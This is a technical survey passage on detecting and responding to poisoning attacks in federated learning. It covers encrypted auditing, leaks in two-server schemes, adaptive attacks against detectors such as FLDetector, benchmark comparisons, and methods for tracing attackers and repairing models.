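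$$E\Big(\sum_j a_j\Delta_j\Big) = \prod_j E(\Delta_j)^{a_j} \bmod n^2 .$$

This covers random projections, the total change in a row of last-layer weights, and an update's inner product with a reference update that the server can read. It does not cover an update's length, which requires squaring encrypted numbers.

The squared Mahalanobis distance has the same problem. Suppose the features x are weighted sums of an update's coordinates and the auditor already knows the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Then

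$$d^2 = x^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x - 2\mu^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x + \mu^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu .$$

The last term is a known constant and the middle one is a weighted sum, but the first contains products of encrypted features. Five features require 15 such products. If the auditor also has to estimate μ and Σ from the encrypted updates, it must invert an encrypted matrix. Fitting a Gaussian mixture also requires exponentials and divisions on encrypted values in every iteration of EM. Additive encryption does not even allow the server to compare an encrypted distance with a threshold.

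Clients could supply the encrypted products themselves, which would turn the distance into a weighted sum, but a malicious client could send false products. For example, with one feature of mean 0 and variance 1, a client whose value is 100 could send encryptions of 100 and 0 instead of 100 and 10,000, and its computed distance would be zero. The server would need proof that the second number is the square of the first.

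Another option is to have a party other than the server hold the decryption key. The server computes each client's features under encryption and passes them to the key holder, who decrypts them, runs the Mahalanobis test and returns only the list of flagged clients. If the features are 200 random projections, the key holder can also test the lengths of updates and compare clients. For the digit-recognition network, the key holder would see 200 numbers per client instead of the 1,663,370 in the full update. Clients have to trust the server and the key holder not to collude, because together they could decrypt every update.

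Some encryption schemes can multiply encrypted numbers as well as add them. Fully homomorphic encryption can in principle evaluate any formula, but it requires much more computation. CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers, is practical for calculations with only a few successive multiplications.

### Auditors that rely on additive encryption

In *A Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Model Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (*IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, 2024), Yazdinejad, Dehghantanha and colleagues proposed combining additive encryption with the two statistical tools discussed earlier, Gaussian mixtures and the Mahalanobis distance. According to the abstract, an "internal auditor" uses these tools to examine the similarity and distribution of encrypted gradients and separate malicious gradients from honest ones, including when clients'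 data are non-IID. The researchers also claim better accuracy and privacy than existing methods, with low computation and communication overhead. According to a 2026 IEEE Signal Processing Society notice for a talk with the same title, the method resists both targeted and untargeted attacks and does not expose sensitive information.

The abstract and the notice contain no figures for these claims. They also leave out who holds the decryption key and how the auditor obtains a Mahalanobis distance from a scheme that cannot multiply encrypted values together. To compute the distance, the auditor must have the key, get help from another party or receive extra information from the clients. If the auditor has the key, the clients' privacy depends on its honesty. The abstract compares additive encryption favourably with fully homomorphic encryption, but additive encryption has lower overhead partly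 because it supports fewer operations. A fair comparison would include the overhead of completing the distance calculation.

SecureDyn-FL uses the same combination of tools, and Soomro and colleagues state that its auditor is a trusted party. The auditor registers clients, generates a public and a private key for each, and examines their updates. Because it generates the private keys, it can decrypt the updates, yet Soomro and colleagues claim that it learns nothing about the gradients. Elsewhere, the paper contradicts its description of the auditor by saying that the keys come from a distributed process in which no single party knows them completely.

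The paper describes receiving encrypted gradients and then fitting the mixture, but gives no method for computing distances under encryption. In a later security argument, a one-time pad protects the gradients during the audit by combining each one with a random mask bit by bit. This hides the gradient perfectly but does not allow the calculations that the audit needs. Most plausibly, the auditor works on decrypted gradients.

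Encryption then protects clients from the server and eavesdroppers, but not from the auditor. Soomro and colleagues leave threats from the auditor to future work. A group of hospitals might accept this if it could appoint an outside auditor under contract, but phone users would be trusting one more company with their updates.

### How a poisoning check can leak gradients

Some systems divide the decryption key between two servers so that neither can read an update alone. In ShieldFL, the first server receives the encrypted gradients. To compare each one, $g_i$, with the previous round's combined gradient, $g_\Sigma$, it adds the same random vector $r$ to both and sends them to the second server. The second server completes the decryption, computes the inner product of the masked vectors and returns the result in encrypted form. The first server then removes the effect of $r$.

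Wu and colleagues found that the second server can remove the noise too, by subtracting one masked vector from the other:

$$(g_i + r) - (g_\Sigma + r) = g_i - g_\Sigma .$$

If $g_i$ = (0.6, 0.8), $g_\Sigma$ = (1, 0) and r = (7, −3), the second server sees (7.6, −2.2) and (8, −3), and their difference is (−0.4, 0.8). Every client receives $g_\Sigma$, so if even one client shares it with the second server, that server can recover everyone's gradient. Even without such a client, the server learns exactly how any two clients' gradients differ. Wu and colleagues also cite analyses that found leaks in PEFL and LSFL, two other two-server systems. They attribute the weakness to comparing every gradient with the same baseline.

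They argue that ShieldFL needs the same noise on both vectors to get the correct similarity, but this is not the case. With a separate random vector s for the baseline,

$$(g_i + r)\cdot(g_\Sigma + s) = g_i\cdot g_\Sigma + s\cdot g_i + r\cdot g_\Sigma + r\cdot s .$$

The first server has r and s, so it can compute the last three terms under additive encryption and subtract them. If s = (2, 5) in the example, the second server receives (7.6, −2.2) and (3, 5), whose inner product is 11.8. The first server subtracts 5.2 + 7 − 1 = 11.2 and gets 0.6, the correct value. The second server gets no useful information because the two masks no longer cancel.

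Wu and colleagues instead changed the encryption to CKKS and masked the results of the multiplication:

1. The first server multiplies the two encrypted gradients coordinate by coordinate.
2. It adds fresh noise to the products, partly decrypts them and sends them to the second server.
3. The second server completes the decryption, adds up the masked products and returns the total.
4. The first server subtracts the total noise, which leaves the similarity.

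The first server sees only the final similarity, and the second sees only masked numbers. According to the paper, this takes two rounds of communication between the servers, compared with four in ShieldFL. CKKS also packs many numbers into one ciphertext. With the paper's parameters, an encrypted update for the digit-recognition network would be about 23 MB, compared with 1.3 GB under Paillier with one number per ciphertext and 6.7 MB without encryption.

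However, the packing does not work as printed, because it stores two coordinates as the real and imaginary parts of one complex number, and multiplying complex numbers mixes the two parts. Storing one coordinate per complex number would fix this but double the size to about 47 MB.

The way the system distributes keys is a more serious weakness. A key centre splits the secret key separately for each client, giving one part to the client and the other to the first server, so that each client can decrypt the combined gradient. The first server and any one client therefore hold the whole key between them and could decrypt every client's update. In an open system, a dishonest first server could register a client of its own. The threat model includes one corrupted server as well as malicious clients, but the security proof does not cover cooperation between them. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge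 that a malicious server could falsify the results of the poisoning check, and they leave protection against this to future work.

The repaired system checks whether each gradient has length 1 and measures its cosine similarity to other gradients. The same approach could support a Mahalanobis test with a known mean and covariance matrix, because the first server can compute features as weighted sums and then multiply them under encryption. Wu and colleagues suggest extending the approach to the median, but that would be harder because finding a median requires comparing hidden numbers.

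Better encryption does not correct a poor audit rule. The system treats the gradient least similar to the previous combined gradient as an example of poison and gives less weight to gradients that resemble it. Some gradient is always the least similar, even in a round without attackers, and it may well come from an honest client with unusual data. An optional filter also excludes clients whose weight falls below a threshold, for which the paper suggests 0.05. In a round of 50 clients with equal weights, each would have a weight of 0.02, so the filter would exclude everyone.

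### Other ways to check hidden updates

The main approaches require clients to trust different parties, and they support different tests.

| Approach | Clients' privacy depends on | Main cost | Tests supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted auditor with the key | The auditor | Encryption and decryption | All |
| Two servers with a split key | No collusion between the key holders | Multiplying encrypted numbers | Length, similarity, distance |
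| Secret sharing | Enough servers remaining honest | Communication between servers | All in principle |
| Encrypted classifier | Whoever holds the key | Computation on encrypted updates | Attacks similar to its training examples |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Secure aggregation | Computation by clients | Limits on each update separately |

In secret sharing, a client splits each number into random parts and sends one to each server. For example, it might split 7 into 52 and −45. Each server can add up the parts it receives without contacting the others, but the servers have to exchange messages to multiply or compare hidden numbers. They can perform almost any test this way, including clustering. Wu and colleagues note that using more than two servers can be more efficient, but that it is hard to ensure most of them are honest.

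Compression reduces the computation such tests need. Comparing every pair of updates from 50 clients of the digit-recognition network takes about 2 billion multiplications of hidden numbers, while comparing 200 random projections per client takes 245,000. The servers should compute the projections, because a malicious client could submit a malicious update with projections computed from an honest one.

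Compression can also rule out some tests. If the server only needs to add updates, a client can pack about 96 32-bit numbers into one Paillier ciphertext, which shrinks the encrypted update from 1.3 GB to about 13 MB. But multiplying the ciphertext by a constant multiplies all 96 numbers by it, so the server can no longer give each coordinate its own weight, which a random projection requires.

A server can fit a Gaussian mixture without seeing any client's features, because the maximisation step of EM needs only sums over clients. Each client computes its own probability of belonging to each component and contributes to the sums through secure aggregation. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Expectation Maximization for Gaussian Mixture Model using Subspace Perturbation* (Li, Gundersen and colleagues, 2022) proves that sharing the intermediate results openly can severely compromise privacy,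 and presents a secure way to compute them without a central server. This approach is less suitable for an audit, because a malicious client could report false probabilities and distort the model used to detect it.

*Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates* (Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues, 2026) uses a support vector machine to classify encrypted updates as honest or malicious. The classifier was right 90% to 94% of the time. Classification took 6 to 24 seconds and aggregation 9 to 26 seconds. If the error rate for honest updates were the same as the overall rate, the classifier would wrongly reject three to five clients in a round of 50 honest ones. It must be trained on labelled examples, so it may miss new kinds of attack.

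Zero-knowledge proofs let a client show that its update meets a condition without revealing the update. The client first commits to each coordinate, which fixes the value but keeps it hidden. To prove that a coordinate x is a whole number between 0 and 255, it commits to eight more numbers $b_0,\dots,b_7$ and proves that

$$b_i(b_i-1)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad x=\sum_{i=0}^{7}2^i b_i .$$

The first condition forces each $b_i$ to be 0 or 1, and the second makes them the binary digits of x. Similar proofs about squares can show that the update's length is at most S. Limiting each coordinate separately is much weaker. In the digit-recognition network, a limit of 0.01 per coordinate still allows an update of length 12.9. The proof must also apply to the vector that enters secure aggregation, or a client could prove that one update is short and submit another.

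Proving the range of every coordinate in an encrypted update restores the protection of a length limit without a second server, but it still lets through attacks whose updates are of ordinary length. For a large model, these proofs also take a lot of computation, which may be too much for phones.

Clients can prove other facts about their own updates, such as that the cosine similarity to the last combined update is above a minimum or that the Mahalanobis distance from a published mean is below a maximum. They cannot prove that an update would pass Krum or clustering, because those methods depend on other clients' hidden updates. Publishing the limits helps attackers, who can adjust an update until it passes before they submit it. An honest client with unusual data may be unable to produce a valid proof, and because the server cannot examine the update, it cannot tell that client from an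 attacker.

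## Testing the auditor and acting on its flags

A model that stays accurate under attack does not prove that the auditor found the attackers. The attack may have been too weak to do harm, or honest clients may have corrected it. An evaluation should therefore measure both how well the auditor sorts clients and how well the trained model works. It should report:

- the detection rate, which is the share of malicious clients that the auditor flags
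- the false positive rate, which is the share of honest clients that it flags, both overall and among clients with unusual data
- the model's accuracy with and without an attack, and with and without the auditor
- for targeted attacks, the success rate, which is the share of the chosen inputs that get the attacker's label
- all of these figures for several attacker shares, including zero, and several degrees of data skew

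The runs without an attack show how much the auditor lowers the model's accuracy. The share of clients sorted correctly is a poor substitute for the first two measures. If 5 of 100 clients are malicious, an auditor that never flags anyone still sorts 95% of clients correctly.

Small tests give little evidence about rare errors. An auditor with a false positive rate of 6% has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 50 honest clients. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an experimenter needs about 300 honest updates with no flags. These updates must also be independent, and several updates from the same client usually are not.

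### What a flag is worth

Suppose 5 of 100 clients are malicious, and the auditor has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%. On average it flags 4.75 attackers and 9.5 honest clients, so two flags in three are wrong. In general, if a share π of clients is malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged client is malicious is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

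The table gives this chance for a detection rate of 95%.

| Malicious share | False positive rate 10% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

An auditor that looks dependable when tested with 20% malicious clients can still be wrong about almost every client it flags in a large network of phones, where the realistic share of malicious clients is probably 0.1% or lower.

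False flags also accumulate over rounds. If an auditor wrongly flags an honest client in 1% of rounds, independently each time, the chance of at least one flag in 50 rounds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Over 500 rounds it is above 99%, so a server that banned clients after a single flag would eventually ban nearly all of them. If the server waited for three flags, it would ban only about 1.4% of honest clients within 50 rounds, while an attacker caught in 20% of rounds would almost certainly be banned in that time.

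Repeated flags are strong evidence when the auditor's errors are independent between rounds. In the first example, each flag multiplies the odds that a client is malicious by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. The probability rises from 5% to 33% after one flag, 83% after two and 98% after three. But an honest client with unusual data tends to trigger the same error every round, so later flags add little evidence.

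### Why fixed attacks overstate a defence

Designers usually know which attacks they will test, so they can adjust the features and thresholds until those attacks fail. A real attacker can study the finished defence and then choose an attack.

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared the performance of FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its previous one, against two attacks. One was Fang's attack, on data with slightly altered images or labels. The other was designed to keep malicious updates close to FLDetector's predictions. The table gives the percentage of attackers caught, followed by the percentage of honest clients flagged, when 20% of clients are malicious.

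| Dataset | Fang's attack | Adaptive attack, one gradient step per round | Adaptive attack, several steps per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 / 0 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 / 0 | 70 / 62 | 0 / 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | not tested | 67 / 35 | 33 / 17 |
| FEMNIST | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

FLDetector detected attackers perfectly on MNIST until the adaptive attack made it useless. The FEMNIST results show that a change of dataset can do the same even if the attacker doesn't adapt. The adaptive attack failed on CIFAR-10 with single-step training and 5% or 10% malicious clients, where FLDetector still caught every attacker, although it also flagged 21% and 37% of honest clients, respectively.

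A fair adaptive test gives the attacker the features, the thresholds and any reference the auditor uses. It should also measure how much damage the attacker can do without being flagged, because avoiding detection may require weakening the attack. In the tests of FLARE, for example, the backdoor did not work in the rounds where the attacker escaped detection. A defence that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against a better attack.

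### Mixture-model detectors and PoisonedFL

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) tested mixture models against an attack designed to work whatever the server's defence. They noticed that older attacks often change direction between rounds, which undoes part of the damage. Their attack, PoisonedFL, pushes the model in the same random direction throughout training. It uses fake clients and needs no access to honest clients' updates.

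In the main experiments, 240 fake clients joined 1,200 honest ones, and the server sampled 10% of clients per round. The table gives the percentage of MNIST test images that the final model got wrong. Random guessing would get about 90% wrong.

| Defence | No attack | Small shift | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 75.3 |
| Median | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 86.5 |
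| FLTrust | 3.4 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 88.7 |
| FLAME | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 88.6 |
| FLDetector | 4.7 | 6.7 | 95.2 | 90.0 |

A designer who tested FLAME only against the two older attacks would have concluded that it was almost perfect, even though those attackers had the advantage of reading every honest update. PoisonedFL was less effective in some other cases. On Purchase, FLAME limited the error to 28%, up from 12% without an attack. On CIFAR-10, 5% fake clients were enough to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is harder to carry out in a consortium of verified institutions.

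They then built two detectors specifically for PoisonedFL. Each computes one feature per client from recent rounds and fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the results:

- GMM-Sign counts how many parameters of a client's update changed sign since the previous round. The count is zero for a fake client that always pushes in the same direction.
- GMM-Magnitude measures the average squared distance from a client's update to the most similar other updates. This is zero when all the fake clients send the same vector. The server needs to know the number of fake clients to decide how many neighbours to include.

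In both cases, the server flags the group with the lower mean, removes its clients and retrains the model with the remaining ones. It flags no clients if the distance between the two means is smaller than the standard deviation of each group, because chance could explain such a small gap.

This rule may not protect honest clients well enough. Suppose every client is honest and the feature follows a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. If the fit divides the clients at the mean, the two halves have means 16 apart and standard deviations of about 6. The gap is larger than either standard deviation, so the server would flag half the clients. Xie and colleagues describe tests of these detectors only with fake clients present, so the false positive rate in clean training is unknown.

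On CIFAR-10, both detectors accurately identified the fake clients in the original attack. Once the attackers adapted to the feature the server measured, they avoided detection and still badly damaged the model. Xie and colleagues also tried limiting how far the final model could be from the initial one. This reduced the error, but the error remained high because the limit did not change the direction the model had moved.

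### Attackers who do not coordinate

GMM-Magnitude, near-duplicate searches and rules that reject the tightest cluster all assume that attackers send similar updates. XFED, an attack that Mouri and colleagues published in April 2026, avoids that similarity because each infected device starts from its own data and exchanges nothing with the others.

Suppose two malicious clients add the same shift p to their honest updates $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. The difference between the updates they send is

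$$(\Delta_1 + p) - (\Delta_2 + p) = \Delta_1 - \Delta_2 ,$$

which is exactly what it would have been if both were honest. Their updates are no more alike than those of any two honest clients, so a similarity test has no reason to flag them. A cluster of such attackers would also be as wide as a cluster of honest clients with the same variety of data.

The shift still separates the attackers from honest clients, so an auditor may detect it by comparing updates with a trusted reference or averaging them over many rounds. Mouri and colleagues accept that a trusted dataset can help the server, but object that the server is not allowed to store client data in federated learning. Public data or examples the operator collected itself would avoid this objection, although they may not represent every client.

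An evaluation of an auditor needs to include both attackers who all submit the same vector and attackers who act separately. Masking is strongest when attackers send identical updates, so testing only separate attackers would leave it out. An experiment that uses only identical updates, however, cannot show whether the auditor would catch attackers who act separately.

### What comparative tests found

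In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested every attack against every defence on two datasets, with two ways of training and with similar and dissimilar client data, for 2,040 combinations. The table gives the MNIST results, averaged over the attacks, when clients took several training steps per round. Each cell gives the percentage for similar data, then for dissimilar data.

| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning | Success of targeted attacks |
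|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.1 / 56.5 | 90.9 / 75.7 |
| Krum | 72.0 / 45.8 | 20.0 / 45.8 |
| Median | 85.9 / 59.7 | 59.4 / 49.7 |
| DnC | 97.6 / 74.5 | 58.5 / 55.7 |
| FLAME | 85.9 / 70.9 | 6.3 / 40.3 |
| FLTrust | 93.3 / 90.8 | 21.0 / 13.8 |

FLTrust was the only defence in the table that worked well on both measures when clients' data differed. Its server trained on data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which many operators would not have. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when clients' data differ. They also found that thresholds and other settings that suited one dataset often failed on another.

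These averages can hide a complete failure. An average accuracy of 85.9% over eight attacks could mean 97% under seven of them and 8% under the eighth. An attacker would choose the eighth, so the worst result matters more than the average.

The benchmark also combines accuracy and attack success into one score, which is the model's accuracy under attack divided by its accuracy without an attack, plus 1, minus the attack's success rate. A perfect defence scores 2. With dissimilar data, the best defences scored about 1.6. Operators need to see the two figures separately, because a model scores 1.6 if it keeps 95% of its accuracy and makes the attacker's chosen error 35% of the time, and also if it keeps 60% of its accuracy and never makes the error.

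Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing defences in isolation, against few attacks and under inconsistent conditions. Their own benchmark covers only image recognition, and because every client takes part in every round, it does not measure how client sampling changes the results.

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six common faults. They then repeated experiments to see how much each one matters.

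| Fault | Share of papers | Example from the new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset too easy | About 30% rely on MNIST | Under trimmed mean, an attack cost less than 1 point of accuracy on MNIST and up to 50 on CIFAR-10 |
| Clients' data too similar | About 50% | Under the same defence, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 80% to 59% as skew increased |
| Slow training method | About 40% | On MNIST, an attack cost 15 points with single-step training and 2 with a faster method |
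| No test on large networks | 76% | On Stack Overflow data, an attack had no effect below 2% malicious clients, even under plain averaging |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | FLDetector failed against an adaptive attack |
| No results for individual clients | 96% | Under attack, most clients' accuracy was below that of the global model |

Some of these faults can make a defence look worse than it is. Slow training gives attackers more time, and leaving out large networks can exaggerate the threat. Because other faults make a defence look better, no simple correction can make old results comparable.

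Overall accuracy can also hide damage to rare classes. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training examples from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% they measured with balanced data. But the average accuracy per class was 27%, because most of the remaining examples belonged to the one common class.

Some of these practices continue. *TinyGuard* (2026) presents a detector based on statistical features of updates and tests it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against common attacks such as sign flipping and scaling, with 10% to 40% malicious clients. The clients do hold dissimilar data, but the study lists final accuracy, convergence and running time as its performance measures, not detection and false positive rates.

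### Choosing a response

After the auditor flags an update, the server must decide what to do with the update and the client that sent it. The main options affect attackers and wrongly flagged clients differently.

| Response | If the client is malicious | If the client is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the update | The attack has no effect this round | The model misses one round of the client's data |
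| Reduce its weight | The attack continues at lower strength | The client keeps some influence |
| Clip its length | The attack keeps its direction but not its force | An update of normal length is unaffected |
| Revoke access | The attack stops until the attacker gets a new identity | The model loses the client's data for good |

Let p be the probability that the client is malicious, H the harm its update would do if it is, and L the loss from excluding it if it is honest. Exclusion is worthwhile when

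$$p\,H > (1-p)\,L .$$

With p at one third, as in the first example, H must be more than twice L to justify exclusion. When many other clients hold similar data, L is close to zero and the server can exclude freely. But if only one hospital has patients with a certain disease, L may be large, and it is more sensible to reduce that hospital's weight or ask it for an explanation.

Revoking access requires stronger evidence because L then includes every future round. Revocation also works only if the attacker cannot easily return. A consortium can investigate a member before expelling it, but in an open phone network an attacker can register another fake client within minutes.

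FLDetector's standard response is for the server to stop training, remove the flagged clients and start again. In the Fashion-MNIST test where FLDetector flagged 70% of attackers and 62% of honest clients, this would remove 14 of 20 attackers and about 50 of 80 honest clients. The malicious share would fall only from 20% to about 16%, and the model would lose most of the honest clients' data.

The server can also apply robust aggregation to the updates that pass the audit. In the first example, excluding every flagged client leaves an average of 0.25 attackers and 85.5 honest clients, a malicious share of 0.3%, which a median or trimmed mean can easily tolerate. But an adaptive attacker passes the audit by making the update look ordinary, so robust aggregation may miss it too. Clipping limits the damage such an update can do per round. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining outlier detection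 with robust statistics, as FLAME does.

### Tracing attackers after deployment

Sometimes the first sign of an attack is a strange error in a model already in use. FLForensics, which Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, designed for targeted attacks, starts from one such error and looks for the clients that caused it:

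1. During training, the server stores the global model and every participating client's update in selected rounds, called checkpoints.
2. When someone finds an input x that the model wrongly labels y, the server computes an influence score for each client i:

$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)\cdot \Delta_{i,t}$$

3. It computes a second score, $s'_i$, in the same way for a random input that it also labels y.
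4. It clusters the pairs of scores with HDBSCAN and keeps the clusters whose average $s_i$ is positive.
5. For each of these clusters, it divides the total of the second scores by the total of the first. It flags the cluster if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the kept clusters together.

The sum runs over the checkpoints in which the client took part, and $\alpha_t$ is the server's step size. A positive $s_i$ means the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely. If the gradient is (0.2, −0.4), the update is (−1, 1) and the step size is 1, the score is 0.6.

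The second score protects honest clients that hold many examples of label y. Their updates make that label more likely for any input, whereas a malicious client's update mainly affects the chosen input. Suppose two attackers each have a first score of 0.6 and a second score of 0.1, and three honest clients each have a first score of 0.5 and a second score of 0.6. The overall ratio of second scores to first scores is 2.0/2.7 = 0.74. Each attacker's ratio is 0.17, which is below the overall ratio, and each honest client's ratio is 1.2, which is above it, so the server flags only the attackers.

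Jia and colleagues report that the method accurately traced malicious clients on five datasets, including clients that used adaptive attacks. Defences applied during training were ineffective in most of these scenarios.

However, step 5 always flags at least one cluster if step 4 keeps any, because the overall ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios and the lowest can't exceed it. So if the model made an ordinary mistake, the server could accuse honest clients. Jia and colleagues describe a way to adapt the method to check whether an error comes from poisoning, and an operator should do this before accusing anyone.

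Storage depends on the number of checkpoints. An update for the digit-recognition network takes about 6.7 MB, so one checkpoint with 100 clients takes about 0.67 GB and 50 checkpoints take about 34 GB. Storing fewer checkpoints saves space but increases the risk of missing the rounds in which the attacker took part.

### Repairing the model

The damage attackers have already done to the model remains after they are removed. The operator could restore a version from before the attack, but usually does not know when the attack began. The simplest alternative is to retrain from the beginning without the flagged clients, which makes every honest client repeat its work.

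Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, reduce that work by having the server estimate most of the honest clients' gradients. The server stores every global model $\bar w_t$ and every client gradient $\bar g_i^{\,t}$ during the original training. It then restarts from a new model without the flagged clients, and in each round estimates what client i would have sent for the repaired model $\hat w_t$:

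$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = \bar g_i^{\,t} + \hat H_i^{\,t}\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

Here $\hat H_i^{\,t}$ approximates how the client's gradient changes with the model. For a model with one parameter, if the stored gradient is 0.5, $\hat H$ is 3 and the repaired parameter is 0.1 higher than the original, the estimated gradient is $0.5 + 3 \times 0.1 = 0.8$. Cao and colleagues found that using one $\hat H$ for all clients, as FLDetector does, could leave the repaired model's accuracy close to that of random guessing.

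Estimation errors build up, so clients still compute real gradients in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks unusually large. If training takes 1,000 rounds and clients compute real gradients in the first 20, the last ten and every tenth round in between, they work in at least 127 rounds, which saves up to 87% of their work.

In one MNIST test, 40 malicious clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced its success rate to 1%, with a 7% error rate on ordinary images. FedRecover saved the clients an average of 88% of the work of retraining. Cao and colleagues also report that FedRecover matched full retraining when the auditor had missed some attackers or flagged some honest clients.

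Khan and colleagues found that FedRecover repaired models less well on harder tasks. On MNIST, an attack reduced accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover restored it to 91%. The repaired models remained 11 percentage points below their original accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR-10. Mistakes by the auditor made the results worse. When it missed 30% of attackers and wrongly flagged 30% of honest clients on FEMNIST, repair raised accuracy only from 66% to 67%, compared with 82% before the attack.

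They also question whether estimation is worthwhile when training is fast. FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy with real updates in a fifth of the rounds, while training from scratch for the same 40 rounds reached about 80%. Storing every update for 1,000 rounds on MNIST took about 200 GB, and the storage needed grows with the number of clients and the size of the model. Cao and colleagues consider such storage requirements acceptable for a powerful server.

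FedRecover also needs records from clients that take part regularly, which a network of phones rarely provides. Like FLForensics, it requires the server to keep individual updates, so neither method works with ordinary secure aggregation. The stored updates are also a privacy risk if anyone steals them.
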